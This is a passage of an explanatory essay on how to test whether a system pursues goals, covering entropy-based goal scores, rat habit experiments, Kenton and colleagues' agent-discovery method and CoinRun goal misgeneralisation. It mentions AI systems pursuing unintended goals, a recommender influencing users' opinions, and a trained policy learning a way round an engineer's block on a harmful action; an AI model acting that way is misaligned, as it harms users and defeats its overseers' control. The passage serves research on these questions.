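MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about goals that a system pursues only as a means to another goal. Suppose a set of variables S lies between a system's decisions and its final target T, so that once you know S, also knowing the decisions doesn't help you predict T. Then the system's score for S is at least as high as its score for T. In the two-step version of the mouse's task, for example, the final reward depends only on where the mouse and the cheese are at the end. The mouse must therefore be at least as directed towards that final arrangement as towards the reward.

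The proof turns any goal about T into a goal about S by giving each value of S the average utility of the values of T it leads to. Every policy then has the same average utility under both goals, so the model policies are the same and the new goal predicts the system's behaviour equally well. Some other goal about S may predict the behaviour even better.

The condition about S is important. Take a woman who wants to stay dry and carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, which is half the time. If we measure her pursuit of staying dry, the model predicts her choices perfectly on rainy days and no better than a coin flip on fine days, so she scores 0.35. Her score for carrying an umbrella is 0, because she carries it half the time and a simple liking or dislike of umbrellas doesn't explain when. The theorem doesn't apply when S is only the umbrella, because the weather also affects whether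 she gets wet. It applies if S includes both.

An investigator may therefore not have to wait for a system's ultimate goal to come about. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent directed at next week's state must also be directed at tomorrow's, if tomorrow's state is described fully enough. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the system values the target for its own sake.

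### Walking past a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 0.3 chance of blowing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, they made good policies worse by replacing a share of the moves with random ones. They calculated MEG for the real reward, and also searched for the utility function over squares that gave the highest score, using a small neural network to represent it. Some of the results were:

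| Share of random moves | MEG for the real reward | Highest MEG found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fell almost to zero as the moves became more random, as they should. Surprisingly, a policy with only 10 per cent random moves scored much lower for the real reward than for the best alternative. This is probably because the model policies are less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, while the tested policies stepped at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A model that strongly avoids the cliff gives steps off it a tiny probability, so only a model that barely pursues the reward fits the tested policies' behaviour. If so, MEG depends on which mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

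In the second experiment, every policy was optimal and the task became easier. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and down the last column:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real reward | Highest MEG found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward fell by about half, apart from a small rise at the end. More policies do well at a larger goal, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. Optimization power is also lower for a larger goal. An agent that cares equally about an easy goal and a hard one will therefore get a lower score for the easy one, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the agent lost interest.

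The other score stayed high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the real reward did. Similarly, a man who would be happy in any café but always goes to the closest one will seem to prefer it until it closes and he goes to another.

In the first row, the highest score for any goal should have been at least 37.8, because the real reward is one of the goals the search was meant to cover, but the search found only 34.3. Searches of this kind can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the result is only a lower bound, and that the calculation may become impractical in larger environments.

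### Cheese that is usually on the left

A policy's score depends on the situations it encounters. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for getting cheese when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The same mouse scores 0.37 if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and 0.69 if the cheese is always there. MacDermott and colleagues also note that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the board. They suggest that interventions might help to separate true goals from ones that fit only under the usual conditions.

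An observer can estimate MEG from a record of behaviour by averaging over the recorded runs, but must also know what other policies would have achieved in the same environment. A short record tends to make the estimate too high. If we watch a coin-flipping mouse once, it either goes to the cheese or runs away. Whichever it does, some model predicts that move with certainty, so the estimate is 0.69, although the mouse's true score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues call the average an unbiased estimate, which is true for a model fixed in advance but not when the observer picks the best model after seeing the record.

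Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't distinguish motivation from ability. The mouse that gets the cheese eight times in ten might have a poor nose or little appetite, and it scores 0.19 either way. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, make this objection to behavioural measures in general. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on boards from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It made optimal moves less often on larger boards and on boards with more walls, although its task was the same throughout. The harder boards seem more likely to have exceeded its abilities than to have reduced its motivation to reach the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to correct for this by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it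 fully used its abilities, so a system that does its best can get the maximum score even on a task it often fails.

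## How do experiments on animals separate goal pursuit from habit?

Experimenters separate goal pursuit from habit by changing either how much an animal wants an outcome or what its actions achieve, and checking whether it behaves differently. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press in order to get the food, or it may press because the sight of the lever triggers the response, since pressing it has produced food before. Psychologists call the first goal-directed action and the second habit. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), habits may also bring an animal to a goal, but it performs them without the goal in mind. This sense of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one based on plasticity and persistence, which a useful habit could satisfy.

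As long as the rat is hungry and the lever works, both explanations predict the same presses, so simply watching for longer won't help.

### Spoiling the food

The usual test is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, and also gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the pellets by making the rats ill after they ate them, and gave a control group an aversion to the other food in the same way. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food for it, those averse to the pellets pressed less than the controls.

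Both groups had fallen ill and developed an aversion to a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding food during the test also mattered, because a rat that pressed and received a disgusting pellet could have learned from that to stop pressing. The rats averse to pellets had learned separately that pressing produced pellets and that pellets made them ill, so they would press less only if they combined the two.

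In Dennett's terms, the experimenters changed what the rat wanted but not its beliefs about the lever. An observer who had credited the rat with the trivial goal of pressing the lever would have expected its behaviour to stay the same.

A gentler method is to let the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before one test they had 45 minutes to drink that flavour, and before another they drank a different one, so the experimenters could compare each mouse with itself. After limited training, the mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever used to provide.

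Animals can fail the devaluation test because they don't know that they now dislike the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then had a single injection that made them ill. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since the illness. In the 2005 study, rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, they performed the final action less often than the controls, but the earlier one just as often. They performed the earlier action less only after tasting the sugar water again. Someone who measured only the earlier action might have concluded, wrongly, that the rats had never been working for the sugar water.

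Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the final action to Pavlovian conditioning, in which cues associated with food affect behaviour directly. If they are right, passing the test isn't conclusive evidence of goal pursuit either.

### After five hundred presses

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how much practice the rats have had. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was spoiled, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as the controls. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response, until the response no longer depends on whether the rat wants the food.

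Two animals can therefore behave alike while nothing changes but respond differently when something does. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when a lever slid into the box. From the first session, 13 rats pressed it almost as many times as the procedure allowed. After one session, rats that had just eaten their fill of the reward pressed less, but after six sessions, eating their fill no longer reduced their pressing. They had also become faster by then, but the number of presses during training would not have revealed the difference.

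But more practice doesn't always produce a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats which had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less, on average, if they drank some beforehand. One reason may be that these rats earned a drink for every few presses. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) notes that animals become insensitive to changes in a reward's value more readily when rewards become available only after an interval. Extra presses then earn little, so the animal has less experience of getting more food by working harder.

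Animals can also ignore devaluation too early in training for overtraining to explain it. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. When the experimenters offered them a familiar lever and a new one, the rats with 31 sessions reliably chose the familiar lever, while the least trained rats did not. The least trained rats probably hadn't yet learned which action produced the food, so it would be odd to say that they had the same habit as the rats with 31 sessions.

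### When the food comes anyway

Another test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as before but changes what pressing achieves. During training, food comes only when the rat presses. The experimenter then also delivers food when the rat doesn't press, until pressing makes no difference. A rat that presses to get food no longer has a reason to do so, whereas a habit should persist for a while. Psychologists measure the connection as

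ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

If food follows a press with probability 0.6 and never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.6. If food is just as likely without a press, ΔP is 0.

The two tests can give different results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which rats with damage to parts of the hippocampal system responded to devaluation but not to contingency degradation. A plausible explanation is that these rats wanted the food and remembered how to get it, but had trouble learning that the connection between their actions and the food had changed.

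### Five attempts to create a habit in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that practice turns goal-directed action into habit in people, as it seems to in rats. Their volunteers pressed buttons for snacks and then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one day.

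de Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce habits through extra practice. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Responses on that side fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points on the other side. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal showed no reliable difference from those who had practised only twice.

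Two of the other experiments closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure. The three-day groups made 8,642 and 11,407 presses on average, at least four times as many as the one-day groups, but adjusted to the devalued snack about as well as the one-day groups did. Three days may be too short to form a habit, since people in one diary study took an average of 66 days. Tricomi and colleagues' volunteers were also lying in a noisy brain scanner, and stress may have made it harder for them to keep their goals in mind.

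Devaluation tests don't distinguish an unusually strong habit from difficulty overriding an ordinary one. Either could make someone keep working for an unwanted reward. De Wit and colleagues suspect that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often fail these tests because they have trouble overriding ordinary habits.

In three experiments, Molinero and colleagues changed the contingency instead. Participants earned coins by pressing a key when a shape appeared. In training, a press in any given second brought coins with probability 0.6, and not pressing brought nothing. In the test, a press still brought coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing now brought them with probability 0.9. Pressing every second of a two-minute block would therefore earn 72 rewards on average, compared with 108 for never pressing.

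In the first experiment, 50 people practised with one shape for 24 blocks and with another for six. They pressed in about nine seconds out of ten before the rules changed and in fewer than four afterwards, for both shapes. The other two experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

Even the people who kept pressing may not have been acting out of habit. Pressing paid as well as before, so anyone who pressed every second would never have seen that waiting paid better. The instructions said that coins could come without a press, but participants had to stop pressing to find out how often. Those who didn't stop might have wanted the coins as much as anyone else but been relying on out-of-date information.

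*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports more success inducing habits with a mobile game. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, so repetition alone doesn't explain why habits form.

### The wasp and the cricket

Dennett's favourite example of rigid behaviour was a digger wasp, Sphex, which he wrote about repeatedly from 1973. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and leaves it there while she goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual version of the story, she did this forty times and never pulled the cricket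 straight in.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described another colony where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few attempts. When George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment in America, their wasp broke her routine after at most seven repetitions on each of three days. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge's probable source mentions the Peckhams' wasp immediately after Fabre's, but he left her out.

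The most systematic trial that Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow to check every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and the other four didn't finish for other reasons. The repeated visits may also be useful, because some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought going back in helped prevent prey from getting stuck.

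Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp fetched her cricket back forty times, which, by the standard of persistence, is good evidence that she was directed at getting it to the burrow. Her inspection of the burrow was rigid, since she repeated it no matter how recently she had last done it. A single routine can therefore be flexible in one part and fixed in another, as with the rats that cut back on only one of their two actions.

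### Food that runs away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed the effects of an action more drastically. He put hungry young chicks in a narrow alley with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If the cup was 10 centimetres ahead and the chick walked 10 centimetres towards it, the cup ended up 20 centimetres away. If the chick walked 10 centimetres away from it, the cup caught up. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

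Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time. Hershberger then switched off the machinery and gave them ten more trials with a stationary cup:

| What moved | Distance compared with the chick | Successful trials | Successful once the cup stayed still |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | Half | 99% | 100% |
| The cup and its surroundings | Half | 94% | 96% |
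| The cup alone | Twice | 35% | 100% |
| The cup and its surroundings | Twice | 22% | 97% |

Most of the chicks whose cup moved twice as far kept chasing it away. Hershberger explains this with the same kind of feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues used to define purpose. A chick normally moves to make the food loom larger, and each step reduces the gap. With the effects reversed, each step increased the gap, which prompted the chick to keep going. On this account, a chick can choose what to approach, but not which way to walk to approach it.

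Chick No. 3 succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck, kept its eyes off the cup and stepped sideways until it faced a piece of glitter tape fixed above the food, then lowered its head to eat. If it looked down too early, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

The chicks' failure is compatible with the simpler explanation that seeing the cup just triggers walking towards it. Hershberger could have tested this by first making the food unappealing to some of them and checking whether they still chased it. But failing to learn the reversed rule doesn't by itself show that a chick had no goal. A test that requires a system to adapt when the effects of its actions change would exclude most of these chicks, even though some chased the food so fast that they slipped and fell.

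## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

A system that pursues a goal should act differently when its usual actions stop serving that goal, provided it can find out that they have. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with two players of noughts and crosses that play in exactly the same way. One knows the rules and searches ahead for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position.

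Now suppose the rules change so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The searching player works out the best moves under the new rule and still plays perfectly. The other player keeps following its table, so it completes a line whenever it can, and loses. It also blocks its opponent's lines, which now stops the opponent from losing.

Nobody could have told the two players apart by watching ordinary games. For Shah, the point of saying that a system has a goal is to predict what it will do in new circumstances, and "wants to win" predicts this correctly for only one of the players. You could say that the other is trying to follow its table, but Shah suggests that this goal may be too strange and complicated to count.

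The comparison slightly favours the searching player, because it sees the new rule, whereas the table has no entry for rules. If nobody told the searching player about the change, it would lose just as the table does. A fair test has to change what a system's actions achieve and also give the system some way to find out about the change.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe wouldn't adapt. Contingency degradation, in which a rat gets food whether or not it presses a lever, applies much the same test to animals. MEG, by contrast, scores a policy in one fixed environment.

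### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues also use a mouse as their example, this time in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse has to choose before it knows where the cheese is. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

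0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

An ordinary causal model of the mouse example has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position afterwards, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. For the position, the mechanism variable is the chance that the mouse goes the way it chose. For getting the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right. For the choice, it is the mouse's policy.

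An experimenter can intervene on an ordinary variable or on a mechanism. Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left-hand square sets an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't plan for it. To change a mechanism, the experimenter has to change every later trial, for example by putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and then let the mouse learn. Once the mouse's behaviour has settled, the experimenter can run many more trials to find its new policy.

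These are the best choices under various conditions:

| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | Right |

If the mouse switches from right to left when only the cheese's usual place changes, the experimenter draws an arrow from the mechanism for getting the cheese to the mouse's policy. If the mouse also switches when only the ice changes, the experimenter draws a second arrow to the policy, from the mechanism for the mouse's position. The last row shows that the change has to be large enough. An experimenter who only made the ice slightly more slippery would see no response, and might wrongly conclude that the mouse ignored the ice.

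These arrows point from later events to earlier ones within a trial, since the mouse chooses before it slips or eats. They don't imply backward causation, because the mouse has learned from earlier trials what its choices lead to.

### Does the mouse care where it stands?

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it presumably cares about the cheese and not about which square it is on. Kenton and colleagues distinguish what the mouse cares about from what it only responds to by cutting causal connections.

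To test whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, the experimenter gives it cheese on half of the trials regardless of where it ends up, so that its position no longer affects whether it eats. If the experimenter then changes the ice and the mouse doesn't adjust, position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model for the experimenter to remove, so the policy still responds to where the cheese usually is.

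A second test checks whether the mouse adapts because of what its choices achieve. The experimenter cuts the link between choice and outcome by making the floor so slippery that the mouse slides to a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that chose in order to get cheese now has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. But a mouse that simply turned towards the stronger smell of cheese might keep responding, even though turning no longer affects where it ends up.

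Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms "terminal" if it remains after the first cut and disappears after the second. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one is a utility, meaning something the system cares about for its own sake. MEG can't distinguish utilities from means, because a means can score as highly as the end it serves.

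The result still depends on which variables the model contains. If the model included the mouse's hunger, eating might turn out to be a means too.

### From experiments to a diagram

The full procedure starts with a list of variables and no assumption about which belong to an agent. For each ordered pair, the experimenter varies the first variable, holds all the others except the second fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. The mouse's world has six variables, counting mechanisms, so this takes 30 comparisons. The experimenter then makes the two cuts for each arrow between mechanisms, labels the decisions and utilities, and assigns a decision and a utility to the same agent if a terminal arrow connects them.

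Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the correct diagram under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions must affect its own utilities, and no two agents may share a utility. Every agent must choose the best policy available, whatever the experimenter changes, and must break ties the same way each time. Only decisions may have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

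Real animals won't meet the second condition, and neither does a mouse that goes to the cheese eight times in ten. However, the procedure will still find a decision under weaker conditions. The model must include the system's goal or some step towards it. The experimenter must be able to change the best policy, and the system must be able to learn of the change and have enough incentive to respond. Under these weaker conditions, though, the procedure may also label some things as decisions that aren't.

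Breaking the first assumption causes a different error. If a robot is helping a person and both want the same outcome, the procedure reports a single agent that makes all the decisions.

The procedure also takes a lot of work. Zachary Kenton, replying to a reader of his and his colleagues' online summary, guessed that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the experimenter may have to repeat each comparison for every combination of settings of the other variables, and each added variable at least doubles the number of combinations.

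### A recommender and a pair of learners

Kenton and colleagues use their method to correct some earlier analyses of AI systems. One concerned content recommenders, which may push users towards extreme views because people with such views are easier to predict. A proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the ordinary causal diagram, no path leads from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the system appears to gain nothing by changing them.

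But engineers might build the model from records of what earlier users clicked on. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would be different, and so would the model's predictions and the policy trained on those predictions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. They add that the researchers who proposed the remedy probably had another kind of model in mind, and that a diagram without mechanism variables can't show which kind somebody means.

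This conclusion seems questionable because a change in people's reactions affects the policy by changing how the system is rewarded. One could equally say that the system has been given a different goal, rather than that it was trying to influence opinions all along.

The discovery procedure also corrects a mistake about a common design for learning programs, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The procedure finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic whose goal is to give accurate advice. If somebody draws the critic as the only agent, the analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, even though the whole program is designed to get more of it. If the modeller leaves out the critic and includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the procedure finds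 one agent, whose goal is to get reward.

Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as correct at different levels of detail. In a comment on their summary, Roman Leventov preferred to treat the actor and critic as one agent even in the more detailed diagram.

### The rewired heater

An ordinary thermostat switches the heater on when the room is too cold. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room instead, the thermostat will still switch it on, and the heater will stay on as the room gets colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues say it isn't an agent.

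If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, though, they would probably have built one that switches on when the room is too warm. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The policy usually stops changing when training ends, so a program that has learned to go right on the icy board will keep going right after the cheese moves. If its engineers train it again, it will learn to go left. The training process is therefore an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't.

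Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals this important point. Shah took a similar view of his noughts-and-crosses table. When a commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggested that a goal was involved in making the table, he agreed and said that the goal didn't have to be inside the system.

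However, almost anything made for a purpose passes the test if its maker is included in the system. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer as an example. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its aim. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer itself as a decision. They call this "not unreasonable", because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But a thermometer that has already been made won't change its scale when the household switches to Fahrenheit.

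Whether to count the maker as part of the system depends on what you want to predict. If you keep the old thermostat with the rewired heater, the room will keep getting colder, but if you order a new thermostat for that heater, you can expect it to work. Similarly, if engineers block a harmful action that a program has learned, a fixed policy will probably keep attempting it, but a policy that is trained further may learn a way round the block.

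A program may still adapt, in some sense, after its training has ended. If it keeps a record of what has happened since it was switched on, it may detect that its steps to the left keep taking it right, and start stepping the other way. Its policy has changed if "policy" means only the way it currently moves. But if a policy specifies what to do after every possible history, the program has had the same policy throughout, because that policy always included this response.

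Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, find the same ambiguity in adaptation generally. An observer can count any change in a system's output as adaptation, or call the system fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who uses Kenton and colleagues' definition has to choose which changes count as adaptation.

### Reflexes, ants and slot machines

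Ryan Carey raised this difficulty in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary. He wrote that the definition works well once the variables are neatly divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but that a physical system doesn't come with such a division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from something that represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have right or wrong answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

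Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that a spinal reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. He therefore thought that the reflex and the ant inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He also wanted a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

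On how to divide the variables, Everitt pointed to the paper's example of a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first round and what that machine paid. If we leave the first choice and payout out of the diagram, a direct arrow remains from how the machines pay to the program's policy. If we then merge the two rounds into one, we get the pattern that marks a decision. The arrow from consequences to policy thus summarises a history of learning. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) develops this idea by modelling how a program learns at each step and deriving a simpler diagram for when the learning has settled.

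Leventov was dissatisfied with this kind of division because it assumes that policies change slowly, over many trials, while people can switch policy in response to a single event. Other people know this and allow for it in their own decisions. He also argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it is observable only through the ordinary variable it controls. And he expected most readers to find it odd to call a system together with its creation process an agent, because they think of agents as physical things.

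Everitt conceded that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He thinks the definition is valuable mainly because the experiment is possible in principle, which helps people state philosophical arguments precisely. This is a reasonable defence of the definition as a way to think about agency, but it is more modest than the promise in the paper to discover agents from empirical data.

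Several of the same researchers later treated agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They rank humans highest, then fish, then thermostats, and think language models probably belong with the creatures that learn from others, because a user can teach a model things in a prompt.

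This resolves much of the puzzle about the thermostat. A single thermostat doesn't adapt in the hours after somebody rewires the heater, but thermostats as a product might adapt within a year or two. Anyone who reports that a system adapts should therefore say how long it took and what did the adapting.

### A ball in a valley

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposes a test that disturbs the state of a system instead of changing how its world works. He calls a system optimising if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and still does so if disturbed on the way. If you knock down a wall on a building site, the builders will rebuild it and still finish the house. A program that calculates the square root of two by improving a guess will reach the same answer even if you overwrite the guess halfway through. But if you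 nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit, so it isn't an optimising system.

This is close to the older test of plasticity and persistence, and Flint accepts what it implies about the marble in the bowl. He counts a ball rolling in a valley as an optimising system, though a weak one, because it recovers from only a few kinds of disturbance. If you add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can recover from many more. For example, if somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it.

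On its own, the ball fails Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose somebody installs a lift at the lowest point of the valley that carries anything that lands there back up to the ridge. Rolling all the way down no longer leaves the ball at the bottom, but it keeps rolling down anyway. The robot might instead wedge the ball just short of the lift. The ball still fails when the test includes the creation process, because nobody designed the valley to get balls to the bottom.

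Flint deliberately leaves out how a system was created. His main example is a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size even after somebody cuts off a branch. Natural selection may explain why such trees exist, he says, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth.

Flint also declines to say which part of a system does the optimising, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment. Flint describes a property closer to having a goal, which he calls retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, but no tiny change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else. But making such a change to the robot requires access to its memory, and a purely behavioural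 test was supposed to work without that access.

The mouse on the ice gets the opposite results on the two tests. It fails Flint's test because it makes only one choice per trial, so if the experimenter moves the mouse to the wrong square after it has chosen, it can't get back to the cheese. But it passes the other test, because when the experimenter moves the cheese permanently, the mouse learns to go the other way.

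## Does past behaviour reveal the goal that will guide action in new conditions?

Past behaviour reveals a system's goal only if a system with a different goal would have behaved differently in the same conditions. This is a particular problem for arguments about dangerous AI, because they rely on predictions about behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, recommends that people stop debating whether future AI systems will be agents and ask how much sense it will make to treat them as agents. Shah mostly agreed, but he raised an objection in a comment. Arguments about AI risk say that a system will do something new once it is out in the world, and that this will lead to human extinction. When asked why it would do that, people usually answer that it will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if "pursuing a goal" just means that the intentional stance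 predicts the system well, the answer relies on the stance having worked so far, and none of the situations so far involved human extinction. Shah concluded that the arguments need some other foundation, such as how the system works inside, trends across earlier systems, or which solutions its training favours.

In reply, jbkjr pointed out that we could also require the beliefs and goals we attribute to a system to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Finding beliefs and goals that do this takes further assumptions about what produces the behaviour, as Shah agreed. Dennett had supplied such assumptions for thermostats and animals, whose goals we can expect to last because engineers or natural selection put them there. For a trained AI system, training is the obvious substitute for engineers or natural selection.

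The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. We know a lot about what mice want, but much less about what a neural network with a trillion parameters might want. One reader agreed that the stance needs some assumption about goals but thought a weak one might be enough. Goals have a special structure, such as being short to state, so there may be few to choose from.

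A short list of possible goals is useful only if we can tell which one is right. In the best-known experiment on this problem, choosing the simplest goal would not have reliably identified the right one, because the wrong goal was at least as simple.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural-network agent to play it on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. They then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored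 the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. The reward was not at fault here, since the agent earned it only for coins. But "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every training level, so somebody who watched the agent play all 100,000 levels could not have told which goal it was pursuing. Watching another 100,000 of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

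Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and counted how often the agent got the coin. It did so in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. This is little evidence that it had learned to pursue coins, because a crude program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, as the coin is often on the way. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in plain view behind it. The coin may still have had a small effect, since Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

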